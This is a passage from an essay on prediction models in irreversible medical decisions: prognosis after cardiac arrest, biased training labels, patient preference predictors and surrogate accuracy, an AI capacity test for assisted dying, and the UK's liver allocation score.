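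That is reassuring about the rule, but it identified fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly. For the others, doctors had at most one sign and had to decide on weaker evidence.

Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because their life support was withdrawn early. On average, these patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did badly with continued treatment. A statistical model built on the main group gave 27 of the 30 with complete data at least a 90 percent chance of a poor outcome. So withdrawal probably prevented few recoveries at these hospitals, which makes the 2016 American estimate look high for hospitals that wait and test carefully.

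Continued treatment does not always lead to recovery. *Identifying Risk Factors for Prolonged Length of Stay in Hospital* describes 571 patients in a Taiwanese registry, where only four of 338 deaths followed withdrawal of life support. About 21 percent of the patients left the hospital alive with a good neurological outcome, and another 20 percent with a poor one. Never withdrawing support would save some people who would have been glad to live, but would also keep others alive who would not have wanted that.

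Even the count of false alarms depends on values. The German study's 68 "poor" outcomes include 25 people who were alive with serious disabilities after a year. Elmer and colleagues counted patients who were conscious but dependent on others as good outcomes, whereas many studies count them as poor. If a patient would accept that dependence, a test that predicted a poor outcome gave a false alarm, even though those studies would count the prediction as correct. Researchers in this field have to make a value judgment before they can measure accuracy, so the two are not separate, contrary to Premise 1.

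### Machine learning from the same records

Treatment can also distort records in the opposite direction. Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes the best-known example, a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. They did die less often in the records, but only because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

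Caruana's team could see the asthma rule because their model had parts that a doctor could read and correct. In the 1990s, researchers working with similar data decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients, partly because they could not tell what other such rules it contained. Alex John London's argument for preferring accuracy to explanation is weakest here, because the measured accuracy was real and following the advice would still have killed people.

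Withdrawing life support hides predictions that were too pessimistic, but successful treatment can make a sound APACHE prediction look wrong. *Identifying early-measured variables associated with APACHE IVa providing incorrect in-hospital mortality predictions* notes that patients with high scores sometimes get enough treatment to avoid the predicted death. Their survival counts as an error in the records, although the warning may have been correct and may even have prompted the treatment.

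A doctor deciding whether to continue life support needs to know the patient's chance of recovery if treatment continues. Ordinary training data record what happened after whatever the doctors chose to do, including withdrawing life support. A more powerful model trained on such data can become better at predicting the doctors' decisions.

When life support is withdrawn, doctors can't observe whether the patient would have woken, which seriously limits the impressive results of prediction models. *A Physiology-Driven Computational Model for Post-Cardiac Arrest Outcome Prediction* (2020) used data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict neurological outcome, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the older APACHE III. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who did well above a random patient who did badly, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Neurological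 Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (2023) handled withdrawal more carefully, by treating it as an event that leaves the patient's natural outcome unknown.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this uncertainty matters. The researchers used early clinical information on 2,497 patients from a single hospital. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them. Withdrawal of life support or another fatal event had hidden it for the other 1,429, so the researchers used the expert estimates that Elmer and colleagues had collected. They trained several versions of a neural network, varying how much influence the experts' estimates had.

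| Influence of the experts' estimates | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three versions have nearly identical AUROCs, the measure many papers report first, and each ranks about 12 percent of patient pairs in the wrong order. But for patients whose outcomes were hidden, the version without expert input differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because it predicted much higher chances of recovery. The version that came closest to the experts did so partly by giving nearly everyone a low chance. For patients with known outcomes, its Brier score was 0.407, worse than the 0.218 it would have received by giving every patient a 68 percent chance, the group's actual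 recovery rate.

If a family would continue treatment for a 10 percent chance, these versions could lead to opposite decisions about the same patient, and no test on the hospital's own records can show which is right. The version that gives higher chances was trained only on patients who were mostly less ill, while the other was trained on the judgments of experts who may be too pessimistic. Testing both in places where treatment usually continues, such as Korea or Taiwan, would be more informative than another improvement in AUROC.

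### Whether irreversibility favors the human

Irreversibility seems to be an argument for accuracy. Suppose doctors are wrong about 5 of every 100 patients they expect to die, and a system is wrong about 2. The three additional errors would require only minor adjustments if they concerned a drug dose that a nurse could correct the next morning, but three patients would lose their lives if the errors led doctors to withdraw life support. The worse and more permanent the harm, the stronger the reason to rely on whoever makes fewer mistakes, and premise 5 does not guarantee that this will be a human.

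A defender of premise 5 can reply that nobody knows these error rates, because a patient who dies after withdrawal might have survived with treatment. This is a good reason not to let a system withdraw support based on its published accuracy. But it is no reason to trust the doctor's prediction instead, since the same deaths have shaped the doctor's experience. Predictions from doctors, guidelines and machines should all have to be supported by evidence from patients whose treatment continued.

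The demand is hard to meet. Elmer and colleagues used a threshold of 1 percent because professionals in an earlier international survey had identified it as clinically relevant. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 patients who fit a rule would recover, researchers would need to follow about 300 such patients with full treatment and see none recover. The German study had 16, none of whom recovered, so the true recovery rate could still be around 20 percent, although the Korean and Italian results make a rate that high very unlikely.

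### What a human adds

One answer is to delay the decision. Six of the German patients who recovered well had at least one bad sign in the first week, and by the second week five of the six had none. Benghanem and colleagues report that some patients wake 12 to 25 days after the arrest. Waiting can therefore save lives, but it doesn't require a human. The 72-hour rule exists because people decide too early, and a program could enforce it more reliably than the doctors who withdrew life support at a median of 76 hours.

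As in the pancreas case, delay can also cause harm. Some patients begin to breathe on their own while still unconscious, and turning off the ventilator then no longer ends their lives. A family that waited, hoping for recovery, may then face either a decision about stopping tube feeding or years of care that the patient would have refused.

A time-limited trial of treatment is meant to limit this harm. The doctors and the family agree to continue for a set period, such as a week, and decide in advance which changes would count as improvement. In a 2021 study of patients with advanced illnesses at three Los Angeles hospitals, training doctors to use such trials was followed by more family meetings and intensive care stays about a day shorter, while the share of patients who died in the hospital hardly changed. The study compared periods before and after the training, so other changes could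 have contributed. A system could propose the length of the trial and watch for the agreed signs, perhaps better than a busy team could. But the family has to agree on the plan with a person who is willing to revise it if the family changes its mind.

Humans contribute most in the conversation with the family, though they can also do harm there. The American Heart Association's guideline reports that clinicians and families disagree about the goals of care for more than a quarter of critically ill patients, and that poor communication may contribute to premature withdrawal. A doctor who says "there is no hope" when colleagues would have said there was a 5 percent chance has made the family's decision for them. In a good conversation, the doctor would tell the family how uncertain the estimate is and ask what the patient would have thought worth the risk. The answer sets the treatment threshold.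 The conversation may also give people time to accept a death, a benefit that no measure of accuracy includes.

If the doctor does none of this and only signs the order, the signature just adds someone to blame. Even blame works poorly here, because nobody can find out whether a patient who died after withdrawal would have woken up, so doctors can't face consequences for getting it wrong. Afterward, a hospital can check only how the doctor decided: whether sedation had worn off, whether the doctor relied on two signs or one, and what the family was told. Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people judge better when they answer for their reasoning than for results therefore fits this decision unusually well.

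A system could keep such a record too, and would probably skip fewer steps. But a record contains only what somebody chose to collect. Doctors withdrew life support from one of the German patients, a 36-year-old whose risk of a poor outcome was only 20 percent according to the statistical model. Goetze and colleagues think that severe illness in other organs probably explains the decision, but their data do not include the reasons, which somebody at that hospital should be able to give.

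## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

When a doctor asks a family what an unconscious patient would have considered worth the risk, the family has to make a prediction too, by inferring the patient's values. Researchers can test how well people and machines do this. People who defend premise 2, that what to do depends on values, often add that machines are better suited to facts and humans to values, but that reply works best when the patient can speak.

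In many countries a surrogate must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. A machine might answer the factual question better than a spouse.

### How often surrogates are right

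*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in 151 hypothetical situations, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. One question was whether doctors should try to restart the heart of a patient who has been in a coma for months after a stroke, breathes with a machine and is unlikely to wake up. Across 19,526 comparisons, surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes made no difference.

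Whether 68 percent accuracy is good depends on how much patients' choices vary. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports that surrogates predicted with 96 percent accuracy whether each of 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time.

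Partners also overrate their knowledge. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over. More than 80 percent felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but only between 35 and 81 percent gave the right answer, depending on the question. Almost 95 percent of the respondents said they would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they lost their mental capacity and were unlikely to regain it. Giving that answer for everyone would have been more accurate than the partners' predictions by at least 13 percentage points.

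Surrogates' errors seem to lean toward too much treatment. According to Meier and colleagues, surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient, and a study during the COVID-19 pandemic found that they tended to choose more aggressive treatment than patients wanted. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told Kusterbeck that loving relatives may refuse to let a patient die even when they know the patient would want to, while an inheritance or medical bills can lead others to stop treatment too soon.

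Better conversations may help more than the 2006 review suggests. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes a trial by Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues in which some of the 171 pairs of patients and surrogates attended two sessions with a trained nurse, who got them to discuss particular medical situations. Those surrogates then predicted the patient's choices correctly 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent in the other two groups, one of which had the patient's written directive. Spouses talking on their own may never discuss ventilators. But the trial tested people soon after the sessions, and most patients arrive in intensive care without having had such coaching.

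### Two designs for a predictor

The same three researchers came up with the idea of replacing or assisting surrogates with a formula. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. Both scores were higher than 68 percent, probably because the situations that suited the rule were easier. Several earlier studies had found physicians less accurate than surrogates.

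In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a full proposal, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would use large surveys recording people's age, sex, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what someone with a given patient's characteristics would choose.

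Critics objected that this approach treats the patient as a member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a design that learns from the individual, described in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, or train it further, on text by or about the patient. The text could include emails, blog posts, records of earlier treatment decisions, questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations with doctors, ideally with the patient's permission. Developers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more times.

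Suppose an 82-year-old woman with heart failure is unconscious with pneumonia and has left no directive. Her doctors must decide now whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stops. A doctor enters her characteristics, illness and likely condition after CPR into the population predictor. The predictor compares her with survey respondents and estimates that 35 percent of people like her would want CPR.

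With the personalized predictor, the doctor or her family describes the same situation and asks what she would choose. The model might give an 80 percent probability that she would choose CPR and cite a letter she wrote after CPR saved her brother, in which she said she would want the same chance. Earp and colleagues also want the system to estimate how strong her preference is and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

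Doctors need a threshold to turn either number into a recommendation. They can calculate it in the same way as the treatment threshold, replacing the benefit B with the harm of withholding CPR from someone who would want it, and C with the harm of giving it to someone who would refuse. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the population predictor's 35 percent means no CPR. If wrongly withholding CPR is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent, and the same prediction means that doctors should try. One reason to set the threshold low is that doctors can stop treatment later if CPR succeeds, but cannot revive her the next day if they withhold it. However, they cannot undo what she suffers before treatment stops.

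Premise 2 therefore still holds in a reduced form. Even if a machine predicts the patient's values, someone has to judge which error is worse. The machine could try to predict her view of that too, but at some point it won't be able to predict everything, and the hospital will have to choose a default that someone should be able to explain to her family.

### What the tests measured

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) presented the first machine-learning version of the population predictor. Two of its developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier published doubts about the personalized design. The team used survey data on 1,811 Swiss participants to train three models: one on demographic facts, one on information that a hospital record would probably contain, and one that added personal attitudes and values. The best model was 70.6 percent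 accurate in predicting whether someone would want CPR, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

In the couples that Meier and colleagues drew from the same survey, 63.3 percent of people wanted CPR, so answering "yes" for everyone would have come within about seven points of the best model's 70.6 percent. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, hosted by a physician and an AI researcher, puts the partners' accuracy at about 58 percent, lower than that simple rule would have achieved. The hosts add that many partners answered "I don't know." If those answers counted as errors, admitting ignorance lowered the partners' accuracy, whereas the models, like Burgess's parole score, always gave an answer.

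The models also predicted answers to a fairly easy question. Survey respondents said whether they would want CPR in their current state of health, which most described as good or better. Their answers are weak evidence of what they would want after a month in a coma.

Tests of language models have given mixed results, and the most favorable did not compare the models' predictions with real people's choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments by 50 synthetic patients. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted 20 more with 70.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy was only 53 percent with five examples and 64 percent with ten. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 conference paper, the same team had GPT-4 predict which of two donor kidneys each of 605 synthetic patients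 would choose. It was 80 percent accurate after seeing five of a patient's earlier choices. The researchers had generated these synthetic patients from real patients' answers. Their choices follow a statistical model, so the scores show that GPT-4 can learn the model's pattern, but real patients' choices may be less regular.

Results have been weaker with human participants. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models set up to imitate particular people predicted those people's choices with less than 60 percent accuracy. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's moral choices about kidney patients, but this hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right about 82 percent of the time, so the examples evidently contained enough information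 for better predictions, and the language models failed to use it.

| Predictor | Reference answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone (2007) | Patients' answers about hypothetical situations | 78.5% (surrogates 78.4%) |
| Best Swiss model (2025) | Survey answers about CPR in current health | 70.6% (partners about 58%) |
| GPT-4, cancer treatments | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% |
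| GPT-4, kidney offers | 605 synthetic patients | 80.0% |
| Language-model "twins" (2025) | Choices by human participants | under 60% |

The rows are not comparable because the questions differ in difficulty. None of them tests the design that Earp and colleagues proposed, a model fine-tuned on one person's writing and records. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say they have not finished and formally tested a prototype. They cite a study in which a language model that had learned from interviews predicted people's attitudes and values about 85 percent as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the version now in development as a "patient co-pilot" that learns what matters to someone by taking them through different scenarios, which is closer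 to interviewing them than to drawing on their existing writing and records.

No test can check a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would choose now. Researchers can compare predictions with what patients said before they lost capacity, or with what they say if they recover. But severe illness may change a person's values, so patients who recover may not reliably report the values they held before.

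Another problem with using stated preferences as the reference answer is that they may rest on mistaken beliefs about survival. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2024) reports that older Swiss people who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* describes another Swiss study, in which 80 percent of respondents wanted CPR and their estimate of survival best predicted their answer. Hunziker, one of the researchers, thinks that many would refuse CPR if they knew the true odds.

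A predictor that reproduced these answers perfectly would also reproduce the mistake. "I want CPR" combines a value (how much someone would go through for a chance of living) with a belief about how large that chance is. A better predictor would predict only the value and take the chance of survival from medical evidence. The 2007 rule did something like this, since it was based on the assumption that most people would accept treatment for a 1 percent chance of a life they found acceptable.

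### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Suppose a bank predicts that a customer would buy a certain house, and buys it with the customer's money without asking. Even if the prediction is right, the customer has a legitimate complaint. Some critics say that a preference predictor wrongs patients in the same way, because respecting autonomy means letting people choose, not just correctly predicting what they would choose.

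But the bank could have asked, whereas nobody can ask an unconscious patient, so the alternative to the machine's prediction is another person's. In Weizenbaum's terms the predictor decides but never chooses, but a surrogate who follows substituted judgment is not supposed to choose either. The objection is much stronger when a predictor replaces a conversation that could still take place. Earp and colleagues (2026) discuss a proposal that would avoid this by having the system draft a directive while the person is well. The person could then correct and approve the draft, which would turn the prediction into a choice.

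Another objection is that a predictor may rely on facts that are not reasons for the patient's choice. Being 82 and female is not a reason to refuse CPR, and the patient might be offended to learn that doctors had treated it as one. Some correlations are more objectionable. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor that learned this pattern would base its prediction that a Black patient wants CPR partly on other Black patients' justified distrust of hospitals. The prediction might be right, but the patient could reasonably ask for a better basis. The same paper also reports that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients, so the personalized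 design would have less evidence of what they want.

Earp and colleagues reply that critics hold the machine to a higher standard than the family. If a grandfather once told his daughter that he would not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery, she can pass this on without knowing his reasons, and nobody would say she had failed to respect him. That is true, but she is reporting what he said, while the population predictor relies on what other people said. The comparison works for the personalized predictor, and works best when the predictor can produce evidence, such as an email in which the patient reacted to a relative's stroke. The family can read the email and judge whether the patient meant it. A fluent explanation without such a document deserves much less trust, particularly since, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, language models can sound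 equally confident whether or not the data support them.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalized predictor has no useful role. If a patient left clear evidence of what they wanted, people can read it for themselves, and if the patient left none, the model has nothing to learn from. But many patients leave some evidence that is scattered or indirect. A woman who never wrote about CPR may have mentioned dependence, pain and her mother's last year in messages over two decades, and her family would not have time to search them all in an emergency. For such a patient, a program that found the ten most relevant passages might be more useful than one that gave a probability.

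Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes were stable, but about 30 percent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If that meant that 30 percent of yes-or-no answers flipped, a perfect record of what patients had said earlier would be right only 70 percent of the time. Such changes limit how accurately families, directives and machines can predict a patient's choice. They do not explain why surrogates were only 68 percent accurate, because those studies compared surrogates' predictions with what patients said in the same study.

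### Where a surrogate's authority comes from

Earp and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. If surrogates had authority only because they predict well, the hospital should find out which person or program best predicts S's choices and follow that prediction, even if this meant choosing a more accurate program over a spouse who was right 58 percent of the time.

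Many surrogates do not see their role as prediction. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. In a study that *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites, 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. The importance of the 68 percent figure therefore depends partly on whether surrogates are trying to predict what the patient would choose.

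Patients seem to care more about accuracy than about family involvement, at least after learning that surrogates often do not know what the patient wants. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still put family involvement first once they were told this. Without that information, more may prefer the family. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54 percent wanted surrogates to decide for them, but the confidence interval, 17 to 90 percent, is too wide to show whether most patients want this.

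Making the decision can also harm the family. Surrogates suffer more distress when they do not know what the patient wanted, as Meier and colleagues note, and this may add to their regret afterward. A predictor could relieve some of that burden by giving them more than their own guess to rely on, but it could also add to the burden. A daughter who rejects the prediction and continues treatment may wonder for years whether she made her father suffer against his will, and relatives who disagree with her can cite the prediction against her.

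How much a surrogate should defer to a program's prediction probably depends on how the surrogate got the role. A patient who names his sister may have chosen her because she is kind, or because she will have to live with the result. Her authority comes from his choice, so she keeps it even if a program predicts his wishes better, just as patients keep the right to decide for themselves even when they decide badly. Next of kin whom the law appoints by default have a weaker claim, because the law relies on them partly for their supposed knowledge of what the patient wanted, and studies show that they often lack it. They still have a claim as the people closest to the patient, but it is reasonable to expect them to consider good evidence of the patient's wishes and to explain why if they decide against it.

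Suppose a predictor is right about a patient's choice 71 percent of the time and the patient's partner is right 58 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated and that each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. When they disagree, the predictor will be right about 64 percent of the time. That is a reason for the partner to think again, but hardly a reason for a hospital to overrule someone who has been married to the patient for 40 years. Earp and colleagues originally wrote that a predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues reply that a system used to check surrogates' judgments or settle their disputes should clearly outperform them. They are right about settling disputes.

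A predictor could help most when a patient has no one to decide for them, because otherwise a doctor who has never met the patient has to guess what they would choose. The 2007 paper also suggested letting people state in an advance directive whether they would rather have a surrogate or the predictor decide. Someone who chose the predictor would have waived any claim to have a relative be accountable for the decision, and would have done so while still able to. A clinician would still be accountable for checking that the system suited the patient's situation.

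### An AI test for assisted dying

Patients who seek to use the Sarco, a capsule for assisted dying, can speak, and the question is whether they have the mental capacity to decide. Its inventor, the Australian physician and campaigner Philip Nitschke, wants AI to replace psychiatrists in judging this. *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (proto.life, 2022) describes an early version as an online questionnaire that would give those who passed a code to activate the device. In *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide who can* (Farrant, 2026), Nitschke describes a conversation with an avatar, after which the device would stay active for 24 hours. He says that early versions of the software work, but nobody has independently validated them, and for now he hopes to run them alongside psychiatric reviews. *The 'Sarco Suicide Pod' and Beyond* (Law Centre for Health and Life, 2024) notes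 that the capsule itself works without AI. Its only use in Switzerland, in September 2024, led to arrests, and the Swiss authorities later said that it was incompatible with Swiss law.

Nitschke's main argument is that psychiatrists disagree with one another about the same patient. If so, there is no settled answer to check an AI test against either, and comparing it with psychiatrists would show only how often it agrees with people whose judgment Nitschke distrusts. A wrong approval is also far worse than a wrong refusal. Someone wrongly refused can ask for another assessment, but nobody can correct a wrong approval after the person has died, and the wish to die may have come from a depression that treatment would have lifted. Under Nitschke's plan, the program's approval would activate the device without anyone having to give reasons, whereas a psychiatrist who finds that a patient has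 capacity can be asked for reasons before anything happens.

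## Allocating donor organs by formula

Hospitals have used formulas to rank transplant candidates for decades, and the United States has done so for livers since 2002. Each allocation is irreversible, because surgeons cannot move a transplanted liver to someone else and the patient who came second may die before another arrives. Yet in many cases no person chooses the recipient. People write the formula and are accountable for it, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that is acceptable, premise 4 can be true without requiring a human to decide each case.

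### How the United Kingdom offers livers

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, introduced its National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before that, it offered livers to transplant centers by region, and each center chose the recipient mainly by need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A working group had spent a year comparing alternatives to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

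NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current procedure. For an adult donor whose brain has died, it works roughly as follows:

1. Staff first offer the liver to the most urgent patients in the country, such as people whose livers have suddenly failed, and then to a few other priority groups, including some children.
2. If nobody in those groups takes it, a computer picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90 percent chance of picking the main list, for chronic liver disease and liver cancer. Otherwise it picks a list of patients with less typical problems, such as unbearable itching, and ranks them by waiting time.
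3. On the main list, the computer leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, and applies rules about blood groups.
4. It calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each remaining patient from 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood test results and tumor size, and six about the donor.
5. Staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score. The patient's center has 45 minutes to reply, and if it declines, the offer goes to the next patient.

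The score is the difference between two predictions. One statistical model estimates how long the patient would survive with this liver, and another estimates how long they would survive without a transplant. Both predictions cover only the next five years, so neither can exceed five.

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old are both waiting, and the predictions for both are exactly right.

| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
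|---|---|---|
| Survival with the transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Survival without it | 3 years | 2 years |
| Years gained in full | 27 | 10 |
| Years gained within a five-year window | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Years gained within a ten-year window | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The 30-year-old would gain 17 more years from the liver than the older patient but gets the lower score. Both patients would outlive the five-year window with a transplant, so their predicted survival with one is counted as five years each, and the score depends only on who would die sooner without it. Doubling the window to ten years wouldn't change the order, because it would have to be longer than 13 years for the 30-year-old to come first.

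One argument for ranking them this way is that the 30-year-old can wait three years, and if another suitable liver arrives in that time, both patients will live. But new patients who are older or sicker keep joining the list, so the 30-year-old may not reach the top until close to death. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a patient who received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years. The patient described being too ill to do anything except nap on the sofa: "I wasn't living; I was existing." The score counts those years of survival the same as years of good health. The groups say that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data.

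### Age and cancer

The problem comes partly from the window and partly from age, which is one of the 16 facts about the patient. Greater age can raise the score if it adds more to the predicted risk of dying without a transplant than to the predicted risk of dying within five years of having one. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the predicted benefit increased with age. The formula predicted a larger benefit for some older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list under the national minimum criteria than for many younger patients with severe disease.

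In August 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients had always waited longer for a liver and that the gap was widening. The *Financial Times* investigated the issue that November, and a liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That claim is stronger than the 2024 study's, which concerned many younger patients, not all.

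The same study also supports the scheme. After 2018, livers went to older patients who would previously have gone without, death rates became similar across age groups, and fewer people died soon after joining the list. The scheme made allocation fairer if fairness means giving everyone on the list a similar chance of surviving the wait, but less fair if it means giving weight to the decades a young person stands to lose. Better predictions cannot show which kind of fairness to aim for, so Premise 2 applies to this choice, which the scheme's designers had to make on behalf of everyone on the list.

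By 2020, the scheme's own monitoring committee was already worried about how many offers patients with liver cancer were getting, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Many of these patients have livers that still work fairly well, so they may not look close to death. But their tumors may grow until a transplant can no longer help, and a formula built around survival on the waiting list may capture that risk badly. Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticized the score's results in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023) and argued that patients and clinicians need to be able to understand how an algorithm reaches its results.

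### What the responsible body did

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6 and 12 percent of patients who joined the waiting list in each year since 2018 died or became too ill for a transplant within 12 months, compared with 10 or 11 percent in the years before the scheme. Survival a year after transplant has not changed significantly. The scheme has therefore done better than the old system in some years but not all, and the COVID-19 pandemic makes the comparison difficult.

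The organization has also changed the formula. In October 2022 it updated the numbers behind both predictions, partly because of the concern about cancer. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital, although this factor had been statistically significant in the models. In making the second change, people overruled a calculation for every patient at once, whereas a physician who overrules an AI system usually does so for one patient.

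An error in an allocation rule can also affect every patient at once. On September 11, 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which changed how many patients appeared in the ranking. Staff removed the change eight days later. Patients who missed an offer during that time probably had no way to find out.

A formal review of the scheme began in 2024. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, which often begins in early adulthood, summarized the draft recommendations in *NLOS* in September 2025. They included a need-based score that could take quality of life into account, an end to using age as an unadjusted factor, a public calculator for the score, and a way to appeal a patient's priority. The charity welcomed them but complained that changes the scheme's advisers had already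 agreed on had still not been made after more than five years.

The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced who would lead its implementation. One of the two leaders is Ian Rowe, a coauthor of both the 2023 critique and the 2024 study of age. It is hard to imagine a dispute about a single patient ending this way, but these critics could show a pattern across thousands of people.

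### How a patient could contest a score

If the 30-year-old asks why the last liver went to someone else, the hospital can check whether it sent in the right information. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* makes centers responsible for reporting patients' details accurately and regularly, and an old blood test could put someone in the wrong place in the order. If the details are right, the patient has little left to contest. PSC Support describes patients' anxiety and frustration at being unable to understand or question their priority.

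The United Kingdom's National Appeals Panel decides only whether someone who fails the standard criteria can join the list. Each of the seven transplant centers has one vote, except the center making the appeal, and four votes in favor are enough for approval. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals. Approval does not move a patient up the ranking, so until the recommended appeal route exists, a patient on the list can ask why their score is low but cannot formally challenge it.

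The 30-year-old may not get much of an explanation either. The patient groups say that the weight of each factor in the score is unclear. A surgeon might truthfully say that the other patient scored higher but be unable to say why, like a physician who defers to an opaque AI system. But a formula need not be opaque. If the rule and its weights are public and patients can enter their own details into a calculator, the rule and those details fully explain the result. Few surgeons could explain their own choice between two patients as completely. The calculator would therefore do more for answerability than having a surgeon sign off on each ranking.

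The people who answer for the rule itself will probably never meet the patient. Doctors on the Liver Advisory Group and its committees develop and monitor the scheme, and the recommendations of the 2025 review went to the medical director and senior managers of NHS Blood and Transplant, according to the British Liver Trust. These people can give reasons for the rule and change it, but it is less clear whether they face consequences. A surgeon can lose a license over one terrible decision, but a committee holds no license, and its members may have left by the time anyone notices a pattern of bad outcomes. Delay and divided authority can thus produce something like a responsibility gap even with an ordinary statistical formula.

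### AI models and the kidney

The designers of a formula like the Transplant Benefit Score have to write down what counts, but a language model can choose between patients without anyone having done so. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a paper presented at a conference in June 2026, tested nine models on pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney and compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier experiments. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini and two DeepSeek models, all of which now lag well behind the best systems.

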